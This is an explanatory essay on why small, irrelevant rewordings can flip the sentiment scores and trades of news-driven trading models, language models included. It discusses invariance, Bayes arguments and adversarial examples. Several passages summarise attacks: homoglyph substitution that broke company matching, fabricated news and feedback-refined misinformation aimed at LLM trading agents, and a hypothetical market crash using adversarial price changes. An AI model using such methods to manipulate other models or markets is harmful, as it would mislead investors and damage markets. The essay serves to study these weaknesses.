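# Why small, irrelevant text edits can change a trading model's prediction

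## How does a trading model turn news into trades, and what does it mean to call it brittle?

A news-driven trading system is a program that takes in news about companies, estimates whether each item is good or bad for a company's shares, and buys or sells on that estimate. The estimate comes from a model, which may be anything from a simple count of good and bad words to one of the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With many of these models, rewording a sentence can change the estimate even when its meaning for an investor stays the same, and sometimes the trade changes too. Computer scientists call any small change to a model's input a perturbation, and they call a model brittle when a perturbation that should not matter has a large effect on the output.

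A short news item, invented for illustration, makes the problem concrete:

> *Norvale Foods raises full-year profit forecast after strong autumn sales*
>
> Norvale Foods, a maker of frozen meals, published the new forecast on Tuesday. Sales in the three months to November rose 9% from a year earlier. "Shoppers came back to our ready meals sooner than we had planned for," chief executive Ines Corvall said. Photo: Tom Brandt

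Neutral edit A replaces "said" with "stated". Neutral edit B deletes the photo credit. Material edit M replaces "raises" with "cuts" in the headline.

An edit is neutral if it changes no fact that bears on the company's value and nobody made it because of such a fact. The second condition matters because if a newspaper changed "said" to "claimed" after its reporters began to doubt the chief executive, the change would convey new information even though the stated facts stayed the same. A material edit changes a fact that bears on the company's value, even if it changes only a few characters. M, for instance, changes fewer characters than B.

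### From headline to order

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a complete system of this kind for a simulated portfolio of ten large American companies and published its design, which trading firms seldom do. The system first uses a language model to assign each headline to one company in the portfolio, or to none. This step is needed because news feeds return items that mention a company only in passing. For example, a search for Microsoft returns a headline about a 13% jump in Nvidia's shares because Microsoft appears further down the article. Rizvani and colleagues checked about 7,000 matches by hand and found no mistakes, though when they compared ten models, accuracy on unaltered headlines was between 89% and 97%.

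A second step gives the headline a sentiment score, a number from -1 to 1 that stands for how good or bad the model judges the text to be for the company. The system takes the mean of the day's scores for each company and then averages the daily means over seven days, so that the signal moves slowly. Separately, a neural network for sequences (a long short-term memory network, or LSTM) takes the last 50 trading days of prices and volumes and forecasts the next day's price. The price signal is the forecast change as a fraction of today's price. The system then adds the two signals together:

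$$\text{combined score} = w_p \times \text{price signal} + w_n \times \text{averaged sentiment}$$

The weights $w_p$ and $w_n$ are at least zero and sum to 1. If the combined score is above the trading threshold τ, the system buys. If it is below -τ, the system sells, which here includes selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall. Otherwise it holds, which in this design means keeping the money in cash. Rizvani and colleagues tune the weights and the threshold on past data, then keep them fixed. The system makes at most one decision per company per day, and the order goes through when the market opens the next morning.

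Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Norvale item scores 0.80 and two other items about the company that day score 0.30 and 0.10, for a daily mean of 0.40. If each of the six previous days averaged 0.05, the seven-day average is 0.10. Suppose also that the price network forecasts a 2% rise, both weights are 0.5, and τ is 0.05. The combined score is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06, which is above τ, so the system buys. If neutral edit A lowers the item's score from 0.80 to 0.35, the combined score drops to about 0.049, which is below τ, so the system holds.

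A change in one item's score changes the combined score by $w_n/(7N)$ times as much, where $N$ is the number of items about the company that day. In the example that factor is 1/42, so the item's score has to fall by 0.42 to cancel the purchase. If the item were the only one that day, its effect on the combined score would be three times as large. The altered score also stays in the average for seven days, so it can affect a week of decisions. Averaging weakens the effect of real news as well as that of a misreading. If the model correctly scored material edit M at -0.80, the combined score would be 0.022, and the system would hold where a reader of the headline might have sold.

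A and B can do harm only if the system passes the edited text to the model. Rizvani and colleagues score only headlines, so neither edit would reach their model. *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) describes a system that also uses the article text. It drops repeated versions of a story, then uses a language model to rate each remaining sentence for relevance to the company and discards those below 0.5. This filter is meant to remove boilerplate such as subscription prompts and legal disclaimers. It would probably remove the photo credit too, in which case B would make no difference. But the filter is itself a model with a cutoff, so a neutral edit to a sentence rated near 0.5 could make it discard the whole sentence. The system also replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, which gives more weight to recent articles and widely carried stories and halves the weight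 of headline-only items.

### The models that do the scoring

The simplest scorer is a list of words that its compilers marked as positive or negative. A common score is the number of positive words in a text minus the number of negative ones, divided by the text's length. A reader can work out by hand how an edit changes this score. If "strong" is the only listed word in the Norvale item, the score is 1/57. Edit A leaves it at 1/57, and edit B raises it to 1/54 because it makes the text three words shorter. The drawback, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, is that a word counts the same wherever it occurs. If the list lacks "cuts", material edit M also scores 1/57.

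Small fine-tuned classifiers take context into account. FinBERT, the best known in finance, is a version of the language model BERT that its developers trained on financial text and then on labelled examples to classify text as positive, neutral or negative. Two research groups have published models under that name, so results for "FinBERT" are not always for the same model. Karaoglu and Gowda reproduce figures of 86% accuracy for FinBERT on a standard set of labelled financial sentences, and 97% on the sentences whose human labellers all agreed. In a separate comparison, which used labels derived from market movements, its accuracy is 71%.

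General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek need no financial training. The user describes the task in a prompt and the model writes an answer. Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the front-page headlines and alerts of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1996 to 2022 and had it sort them into good and bad news for the market. With these models, the wording of the prompt can affect the result, as well as the wording of the news.

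A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Older methods gave a word the same embedding everywhere, but models such as BERT and ChatGPT adjust each embedding according to the surrounding words, so "raises" has a different embedding before "forecast" than before "concerns".

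### Language models with customers' money

Evidence on professional use is limited. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 practitioners, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds, and 19 said AI was at least somewhat commonly used in their industry for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading. The researchers recruited this small sample by personal invitation and asked about the industry rather than the respondent's own firm.

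Retail use is easier to document. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks on its own, to a separate account holding only the money the customer puts there. Its terms warn that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one and may misinterpret instructions. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), customers had opened over 150,000 such accounts by late September, when the company began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The demonstration offered a choice of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8, all newer than the models Rizvani and colleagues tested. Other brokers, including eToro and Public, also let customers connect their own agents.

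Robinhood's agent accounts still hold a small share of its customers' money. They held more than 250 million dollars in late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript of the company's results call. That is about 0.06% of the 395.9 billion dollars in total customer assets that Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September.

An agent does not have to follow the combination rule. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) models an agent as a single function that takes in market data and text and returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The paper's test agent is 130 lines of code around one call to a language model. This design has no separate sentiment score for an engineer to inspect, and no fixed seven-day average to dilute a misreading before it becomes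 an order.

Human review offers limited protection. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a product page, lists approval of each trade as the default setting. But a customer who sees a proposal to buy Norvale cannot tell that the agent would have proposed nothing if the article had used "stated".

### Brittleness and ordinary error

A model is brittle if its output changes a lot after a small change in the input that should not matter. Whether a change should matter depends on its bearing on the company's value, not on how many letters it alters, so a large response is correct for M but a fault for A. An output is invariant under a stated set of edits if none of them changes it. It is reasonable to demand invariance under neutral edits because they give an investor nothing new to act on.

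A "large" change can be measured in two ways. One is sensitivity, the amount the output moves for a given change in the input. The other is the flip, for which we must specify whether the item's label or the trade flipped. In the worked example, the item's score fell from 0.80 to 0.35, which many systems would still class as positive, yet the trade flipped from buy to hold. An item can also flip from positive to negative while the combined score stays well clear of the threshold and the trade stays the same. A general-purpose language model may also give different outputs when it receives exactly the same text twice, so only the change beyond this run-to-run noise should be attributed to the edit.

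A trading system can also fail at the step that matches headlines to companies, as Rizvani and colleagues demonstrated. They took nine headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024 and replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same on screen. FinBERT's sentiment scores moved by 0.08 or less on eight of the headlines and by 0.22 on the other, and none changed sign. But the matching step, which had linked eight of the headlines to Nvidia before the edit, linked none afterwards. Testing only the sentiment scores would have made the model look fairly stable, even though the system had lost all its Nvidia news for the day.

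Brittleness is different from being wrong about the market. A model that gives the same useless answer to every rewording of an article is stable, and so is the word list that scores "raises" and "cuts" alike. Forecasts are also often wrong even when the text analysis works. Chen and colleagues found that the monthly share of good news, as ChatGPT classified it, helped to predict the next month's market return but accounted for only 1.37% of the variation. In Karaoglu and Gowda's test of 480 cases from 20 companies, language models without financial training did not beat simple baselines. Neither result shows whether a model's predictions change when an article is reworded.

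A model can also be accurate on average but brittle. For example, it might classify 90 of 100 headlines correctly, then get 90 right again after someone makes a neutral edit to each headline, but misclassify a completely different ten. Its accuracy is unchanged, but ten answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so the flip rate, the share of inputs whose prediction flips after an edit, is 20%. Accuracy doesn't measure these flips because it doesn't compare predictions on two versions of the same text.

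### Random and searched-for edits

How often a model fails also depends on how the tester picks the edits. A random edit is a perturbation chosen without looking at how the model reacts. A tester who draws synonyms by lot makes random edits, and so does a news agency that switches from "said" to "stated" because of its house style. A searched-for edit is one chosen because it changes the model's output. For example, a tester might try many rewordings of the Norvale item and keep the one that turns a buy into a hold. Text altered by a searched-for edit is called an adversarial example.

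A model can be unlikely to change its trade after one random edit, yet likely to change it when someone searches for an edit that works. Suppose each neutral rewording has a 1% chance of flipping the trade, and that these chances are independent (in practice they would not be, quite). Someone who can try 100 rewordings then has a probability of 1 - 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of finding at least one that flips it. The 1% figure is relevant to a trader who worries about ordinary variation between news outlets, and the 63% figure to one who worries about an opponent with access to the model.

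Some published attacks fall between these cases. Rizvani and colleagues applied the Cyrillic substitution by a fixed rule and did not adjust it for each headline based on the model's answers, but they chose it knowing that such letters can mislead language models. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of what house style or a missing photo credit would do. Wang and Saxena similarly distinguish their own fabricated news items, which they wrote once without querying the target, from AutoRedTrader, an earlier system that refines misinformation using feedback from the agent under attack. Fabricated news adds a claim about the company that would matter if true, so it is not a neutral edit, and an agent that responds to it may be gullible without being brittle.

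## Why should a neutral edit leave the prediction unchanged?

A forecaster who reads a news item wants to estimate P(R | t), the probability of each possible return R on the company's shares given the text t. Two versions of an article call for different forecasts only if a reader can learn something different about the return from each, so a model should ignore neutral edits. This argument needs some care, because a model normally sees only one version of an article and has no record of whether anyone edited it.

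Even a true and important statement may not help a forecast if the share price already reflects it. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, turned about 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into embeddings and averaged them for each American company and month. They could predict about 10% of the variation in these averages from each stock's industry and 132 standard measures of the stock. The predictable part did little to forecast returns. A portfolio built on the remainder had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above cash, divided by its variability) of 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the best of the other known strategies they examined. Among larger companies the figures were 1.4 and 0.9. When they used language models trained only on earlier text, the portfolio did less well but still beat the other strategies. A prediction should therefore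 respond to what an article adds to existing knowledge, such as Norvale's higher profit forecast on the day it comes out, and never to the photographer's name.

### Tossing a coin for the edit

Suppose a reader of the original Norvale article, t, thinks the shares have a 60% chance of rising the next day. A tester now tosses a coin, makes edit A ("said" to "stated") if it lands heads, and tells the reader that it did. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new estimate is

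$$P(\text{up} \mid t, \text{heads}) = \frac{P(\text{heads} \mid t, \text{up}) \times P(\text{up} \mid t)}{P(\text{heads} \mid t)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The coin lands heads half the time whatever the shares do next, so the estimate stays where it was. The same holds for any edit e that someone makes by a procedure that takes no account of the company's prospects, such as following a house style:

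$$P(R \mid t, e) = P(R \mid t)$$

Suppose instead that a sub-editor who doubts some company forecasts makes the same change to 40% of the articles that precede a fall and 20% of those that precede a rise. A reader who knows these rates should lower the estimated probability of a rise from 60% to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 43%. The edited article is identical to the one the coin produced, but here the edit is evidence of a fall because she makes it more often before one.

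The equation applies to edits found by search as well as to random ones. Someone searching for an edit chooses it based on the model's answers, which depend only on the text and on run-to-run noise, so the choice adds no information about Norvale beyond what is already in t. A good forecast therefore should not change under either kind of edit. An attacker who picks Norvale because of inside knowledge would be an exception.

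There is a gap in the argument so far, which material edit M exposes. A tester could also toss a coin to decide whether to change "raises" to "cuts", and the equation would still hold, since typing "cuts" into a private copy does Norvale no harm. Yet a model that ignored M would be a poor forecaster. The equation describes a reader who has seen the original and knows about the edit, whereas a trading model sees only the edited text, t′. Its best forecast is an average over the ways in which that text could have come about:

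$$P(R \mid \text{model sees } t') = q \times P(R \mid t) + (1-q) \times P(R \mid \text{an author wrote } t')$$

Here q is the probability that t′ is a tester's edited copy of t. Suppose shares rise after 30% of genuine reports that a company has cut its forecast, and one in a thousand articles reporting a cut is a tester's edited copy, so q = 0.001. The best forecast after M is then 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.3, or about 30%. The model should therefore change its prediction, even though this company's shares still have a 60% chance of rising.

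For edit A the same formula gives a different result. If news agencies choose between "said" and "stated" by house style, shares are equally likely to rise after articles that differ only in that word. Both terms are then 60%, so their average is 60% for any value of q. If the word choice were slightly informative, and shares rose after 59% of otherwise identical articles with "stated", a good forecast could fall by at most one percentage point. Edit B deletes the photo credit. If the coin decides the deletion and the photographer's name has no connection with the sale of frozen meals, the credit provides no information about the return, and the forecast should again stay at 60%.

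We can therefore demand an unchanged forecast only if the edit meets two requirements. The decision to make it must not depend on the company's prospects, and a reader who doesn't know about the edit must be able to learn the same things from either version. In the earlier worked example, edit A lowered the article's score from 0.80 to 0.35. That drop would be justified only if articles with "stated" were much worse news for the company than otherwise identical articles with "said".

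In *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2021) built a forecasting method on a similar idea. They assume that each article has a hidden sentiment score between 0 and 1. A higher score makes a positive return more likely and shifts the article's mix of words towards positive ones. They divide the vocabulary into sentiment words and neutral words, and assume that the counts of the two groups are independent. Under these assumptions, swapping one neutral word for another leaves the estimated score unchanged.

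Ke and colleagues use returns rather than intuition to decide which words are neutral. They keep words that tend to appear in articles accompanied by positive returns, or by negative ones, and leave the rest out of the model. A tester could check "said" and "stated" in the same way before calling edit A neutral. Because the check counts words one at a time, it could miss a word that matters only in combination with another.

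### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement a formal definition. Let Z be an attribute of the text that should not matter, such as the choice between "said" and "stated". Let X(z) be the article as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

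$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

with exceptions allowed only in cases that have zero probability. The word "counterfactual" refers to the version that nobody published. This is a strict standard. It applies to every article the model might meet, so one pass on Norvale proves little, and a shift of 0.01 in a score breaks it even if no label or trade flips. A trader might settle for something weaker, such as no flipped trades.

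With edit A, a tester can write both versions and run the model on each. Veitch and colleagues also considered attributes that are hard to change by hand, such as the overall tone of a review. For these, they looked for a pattern that invariance would produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on how the text is related to the label, which is what the model learns to predict.

In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful. The text causes the label, because people read the review before they vote. Whether the review is positive or negative should not matter, but this attribute may still be associated with the votes through a common cause. For instance, people who buy books might both write kinder reviews and give more helpful votes. In this case, an invariant model's predictions are independent of the attribute, written f(X) ⊥ Z, so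 positive and negative reviews receive the same distribution of predictions.

In the other example, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Now the label causes the text, because the reviewer writes the review to explain a rating. The irrelevant attribute is the film's genre. An invariant model satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, where Y is the label, so among films with the same rating, every genre receives the same spread of predictions. Across all films the predictions may differ by genre, since some genres may get better ratings. (This second condition can also apply when the text causes the label, if the association between label and attribute is purely spurious and comes from the way someone selected the data.)

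A model can satisfy the relevant independence condition and still fail the perturbation test. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, for a yes-or-no prediction, no set of independence conditions puts any limit on how often a change in Z flips the answer. For example, a contrived model could label "said" articles positive if they have an even number of words, "stated" articles positive if they have an odd number, and all other articles negative. If odd and even lengths are equally common with both verbs, half the articles in each group are labeled positive, so the label is independent of the verb. But edit A changes the verb without changing the word count, so it flips every label. Comparing a model's average scores for two news agencies would not reveal such flips.

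Fawkes and Evans also showed that it matters how broadly we define Z. For data with discrete values, they proved that in almost all causal models an invariant function can use only the inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, the function must give the same output for all of them. The choice between "said" and "stated" affects one word of the Norvale article, but the choice of journalist could affect nearly all of them. Requiring exact invariance to the journalist might therefore leave a model with no usable information. Paraphrase may be an exception to the "almost all" result, because two journalists can report the same 9% rise in different words. Even so, a tester can better justify requiring invariance to a short list of specific edits than to style in general.

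### Why an accurate model can fail

Accuracy does not measure how often neutral edits change a model's predictions. A model can even gain accuracy by relying on an irrelevant attribute, as long as that attribute happens to correlate with the label.

Veitch and colleagues demonstrated this with the language model BERT and Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. They trained models to predict either a review's helpfulness or whether the product had a "clothing" tag, using data arranged so that the review's sentiment matched the label in only 30% of cases. As they raised this match rate in the test data, the accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply. At 80%, the helpfulness model did worse than chance because it had learned to use an association that no longer held. Models trained to depend less on sentiment did better on the changed data but somewhat worse on data like the training set, so testing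 only on the latter would have favored the more brittle models.

The same could happen with news. Suppose that during the training years, the agency that writes "stated" mostly covered companies in decline. A model might learn to treat "stated" as a reason to sell, which would improve its measured accuracy until the agency widened its coverage.

Invariance can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic customer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to the reviewer's enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail, even though detail makes reviews more helpful in every setting. Invariance to a neutral edit loses nothing, because both versions contain the same information about the company's value.

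### Does the text cause the return?

A trading model's label determines which of the two causal pictures fits it. If the label is a human judgement of a sentence, as in the data used to train FinBERT, the text causes the label, because the annotator reads the sentence before judging it. The causal relationship is more complicated when the label is a return.

In the model that Ke and colleagues use, the text and the return have a common cause. Norvale sells more frozen meals, which leads to both the article and a higher share price. Neither the text nor the return has to cause the other, so the model matches neither of the cases that Veitch and colleagues analysed.

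Sometimes the text does affect the return. In *Journalists and the Stock Market*, Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2012) added the identity of the day's *Wall Street Journal* columnist to a standard statistical model of daily returns on the Dow Jones index. This raised the share of variation that the model explained by about 35%. The increase is relative to what the standard variables explained, so it does not mean that columnists account for 35% of market movements. The columnists wrote on a schedule unrelated to market events, so it is hard to attribute the association to the day's events.

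Market returns also affect what journalists write. The finance researcher Diego Garcia found that market falls influence columnists' writing more strongly than rises do, according to Tuck School of Business' *When Journalists Talk, the Market Listens*. A forecaster can exclude this effect by training only on returns after publication. Ke and colleagues instead match each article with the return on its publication date, which may include price movements the article reports.

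Company news probably fits the common-cause case best, with some influence in each direction. Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule, under which an invariant model's predictions are independent of the irrelevant attribute once we hold fixed a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the two. For company news, that means comparing articles about equally good events, but nobody can directly observe how good an event is, and the return is a noisy substitute. Requiring equal average scores for all agencies would also be a mistake, because an agency that covers weaker companies should have lower-scoring articles. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method throws away too much information in situations like this. A trader can avoid the problem by making edit A on a private copy and running the model on both versions.

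### Edits that the author makes

The changes companies make to their own documents can be informative. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, studied all the regular quarterly and annual reports that American companies filed with the regulator from 1995 to 2014. Companies typically repeat what they wrote last time, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an active change is therefore a signal about the company.

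In "Lazy Prices", a portfolio that bought shares of companies that had not changed their reports and bet against those that had earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what its exposure to standard risks would explain. Changes in annual reports also predicted later earnings, profitability, news announcements and bankruptcies. Prices did not react when the changed reports came out, which suggests that investors had overlooked the changes.

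These results do not show that neutral rewording predicts returns, because the changes Cohen and colleagues measured include new facts, such as a new risk, as well as rewordings of old ones. The 1.88% is also the top of their reported range. The opportunity may have shrunk since their data ended. *Time Variation in the News–Returns Relationship* reports that the delay in prices' response to news articles was roughly half as large in 2015–2018 as in 1996–2000, though this finding concerns news, not company filings.

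Even so, *Lazy Prices* is a good reason to distinguish a tester's edit from a company's own edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 52% of companies that repeat last year's paragraph about risks go on to beat the market, compared with 45% of those that reword it. If a tester rewords a repeated paragraph without changing any facts, the company's chance of beating the market is still 52%. But a model given both years' reports should forecast about 45%, because companies themselves wrote almost all the reworded paragraphs it is given. Calling this model brittle would be unfair. The same edit is a fair test of a model given only the current report, since it has no earlier version for comparison.

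### Edits that other traders read

The coin-toss argument also assumes that the edit doesn't affect the price, which is true when a tester edits a private copy but may not be when the article is published. Fedyk (2024), in *Front‐Page News*, studied the Bloomberg terminal, a data and news service for finance professionals, where some articles received a prominent "front-page" position for reasons unrelated to their importance. In the first ten minutes after these articles appeared, trading volume was 240% higher and price movements were 176% larger than for equally important articles elsewhere. An earlier draft, Fedyk (2017), *Front Page News*, reports that neither an algorithm nor working finance professionals could tell the two groups apart by their content.

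This example concerns an article's position rather than its wording, but it shows that a change can affect the return without adding any facts and without anyone considering the company's prospects. Prices fully reflected front-page articles within an hour, and the response to the other articles eventually caught up, so a ten-minute forecast should take account of position, while a forecast for the next month can probably ignore it. The system that Rizvani and colleagues built places its orders at the next morning's opening, which would usually be too late to use most of the difference in speed.

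If the other readers are trading models, a misreading could become self-fulfilling. In *The Black Tuesday Attack*, Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) argue that someone could crash a stock market this way, though by altering share prices rather than text. Investment firms keep their models secret, but those models probably learn from data similar to what is public, so the attacker would first train a forecasting model on public data. The attacker would then search for a set of small price changes, in shares that are cheap to influence, that makes this model forecast a sharp fall in an index such as the Nasdaq, and would trade those shares to create the same changes in the real market. Adversarial examples often work on models other than the one used to find them, so Hofweber and colleagues expect the firms' models to forecast a fall too. If enough firms sold in response, the market would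 fall as forecast.

Hofweber and colleagues make an argument but did not run an experiment. They concede that other investors' trades could undo the planned price changes, and that nobody can predict how long a fall would last. The argument depends on many firms making the same mistake and acting on it with enough money to move the market. They do identify a problem for anyone checking a model afterwards, because the forecast would look accurate.

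The argument also applies to text if many trading systems misread the same wording. Suppose a news agency tosses a coin to choose between "said" and "stated", publishes the Norvale article with "stated", and several large funds sell because their models share a weakness. The shares are now less likely to rise than if the article had used "said", so a lower forecast is correct. To make such forecasts reliably, a model would have to predict how other models will react. A model whose forecast drops only because it shares the weakness is right by luck, and it will be wrong whenever the other funds don't trade or the price recovers before the model sells.

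### A test of neutrality

A tester can ask three questions about an edit. Do both versions contain the same facts about the company? Would a reader who didn't know about the edit draw the same conclusions from either version, including conclusions about how other traders will react? Did whoever made the edit choose it independently of the company's prospects? If all three answers are yes, a good forecast should stay the same. The table applies these questions to edits of the Norvale article and of a Norvale annual report.

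| Edit | Same facts? | Same implications? | Independent of prospects? | Should the forecast stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester changes "said" to "stated" by coin toss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tester searches for a synonym that flips the trade and finds "stated" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tester deletes the photo credit by coin toss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tester changes "raises" to "cuts" by coin toss | No | No | Yes | No |
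| A tester changes "said" to "claimed" by coin toss | Yes, on the surface | No, it suggests doubt | Yes | No |
| A tester deletes "from a year earlier" | No, the basis of comparison is gone | No | Yes | No |
| Norvale rewords its own paragraph about risks | Perhaps | Perhaps not | Probably not | Not necessarily |

The question about implications is the hardest to answer because it calls for judgement. A tester can show both versions to people who know the industry, without saying which is the original, and ask whether they would value the company differently. For common words, the tester can also check statistically whether returns differ after real articles that use one word or the other in otherwise similar contexts. If they do, the size of the difference is a guide to how far a good forecast may move.

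## How can a small change in the text cause a large change in the output?

A language model computes its sentiment score from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text's tokens. A neutral edit changes some of these numbers, and several later steps in the computation can enlarge the change. Some of these steps occur even in very simple models.

### Gradients and Lipschitz constants

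Let f(x) be the score that a model gives to an input x consisting of n numbers. The gradient of f at x is a list of n slopes, one per number. Each slope is the rate at which the score rises when that number rises and the others stay fixed. If $g_i$ is the slope for number i, a small perturbation δ changes the score as follows:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

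The gradient describes sensitivity near one input only. The slopes could be almost flat around the Norvale item and steep around another article.

The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, or, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, define it, the smallest K for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K \times \text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

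For a smooth function, K is the steepest slope anywhere. If the slopes have no upper limit, no such K exists and the function is not Lipschitz.

A classifier that chooses between positive and negative usually first computes the log-odds z, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". It is zero when the two are equally likely. The classifier then converts z into the probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This curve is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 0.25, so lowering z by 0.5 can lower the probability by at most 0.125. Lowering z from 0.2 to -0.3 reduces the probability from 0.55 to 0.43, which is almost the maximum drop. Lowering z from 4 to 3.5 reduces it only from 0.982 to 0.971.

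With text, K also depends on how we measure the distance between two articles. If we count altered characters, material edit M ("raises" to "cuts") is a small change, so a model with a very low K would miss it. A good model needs to respond strongly to some small edits and barely to others, and a single K for the whole model cannot show whether it does.

### Many small effects

Suppose a model computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.05 or -0.05. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.01 can reduce the log-odds by lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each shift lowers the log-odds by only 0.0005, but the 1,000 shifts together lower them by 0.5. If the log-odds started at 0.2, they fall to -0.3, and the label flips from positive to negative.

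If a coin decides the direction of each shift, most of the effects cancel out. The log-odds then typically move by about √1000 × 0.0005, or 0.016. A fall of 0.2 would be more than twelve times that, so random shifts of this size would practically never flip the label. In general, with n inputs, weights of size m and shifts of size ε,

$$\text{worst-case change} = n\,\varepsilon\,m \qquad \text{typical random change} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,m$$

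The worst case is √n times as large as the typical random case, and language models have many inputs. LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so the 57 words of the Norvale item become at least 233,000 numbers, and √n is about 480.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this arithmetic is the main cause of adversarial examples. In a linear model, doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, and the effect is the same whatever the starting input. The paper argued that neural networks behave too much like linear models because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Earlier researchers had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear.

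"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The method computes the gradient of the model's error once, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases that error. People could still read the digits after shifts of 0.25, but the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Shifts of the same size made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks trained on randomly shifted pixels still misclassified 86% to 90% of the images shifted using the gradient, so that training gave almost no protection.

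The linear classifier shows that a model can be brittle without being nonlinear, but it is less clear that linearity explains brittleness in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined an image network of a common type that is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. The original and altered images lay many regions apart, whereas under the linear explanation they should lie in the same region or nearly so. The directions given by the gradient method also crossed more boundaries than random directions did. Small effects can still add up to a large one in such a network, but its slopes change between the two images, so the gradient at the original image is an unreliable guide to the total.

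Someone editing an article can only change its text, not shift every number by 0.01, but small effects can add up across words too. Suppose 25 words in an article each have two neutral synonyms, one of which raises the log-odds by 0.02 and the other lowers them by 0.02. Choosing the lowering synonym every time reduces the log-odds by 0.5. Choosing each synonym by coin flip typically moves the log-odds by 0.1, with about a 2% chance of lowering them by more than 0.2. The gap between random and deliberately chosen edits is smaller here than with 1,000 inputs.

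### Layers

Each layer of a neural network can amplify a change it receives from the previous layer. The Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. If each of ten layers can multiply a change by up to 1.5, the whole network can multiply it by at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A shift of 0.01 in the input could then become a shift of as much as 0.58 in the output.

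This is an upper bound, and the actual figure may be far lower. To reach 58, the change must enter every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose odd-numbered layers multiply horizontal changes by 1.5 and vertical ones by 0.5, and even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each layer still has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so the bound is still 58. But every pair of layers multiplies any change by 0.75, so less than a quarter of it remains after ten layers. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, which can erase a change. Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is intractable in general, even for networks simpler than language models, so researchers often have only a bound that may be loose.

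Layer normalisation can stretch changes by much more than 1.5 times. It subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation to keep them on a standard scale. If the numbers are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the division multiplies the remaining differences by about 100. Designers usually add a small constant to the denominator, which limits this factor.

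In a nonlinear model, the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the article. In a linear model that counts words, replacing "said" with "stated" changes the weighted sum by the same amount every time, so a tester could measure the effect once. A nonlinear model might leave the scores of 99 articles unchanged after the same edit and flip the label of the hundredth. Nonlinearity also lets a model treat "cuts" as bad news before "forecast" and good news before "debt".

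Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can in principle resist small perturbations by keeping its output nearly constant around each training example, while still giving different examples different outputs. A linear model can't do this. However, ordinary training doesn't require it, because it rewards correct answers on the training texts and doesn't penalize a different answer to a reworded copy.

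### From characters to tokens

The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a word's embedding, but there is no text halfway between "said" and "stated". Replacing one with the other moves the embedding in a single jump, and the gradient at the starting point may be of little use for predicting the score at the end point.

A misspelling can cause a larger jump. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually keeps a common word such as "raises" whole, but it may split the misspelling "riases" into several fragments that seldom occur together. The model then receives a different number of tokens, with different embeddings, even though a reader hardly notices the mistake.

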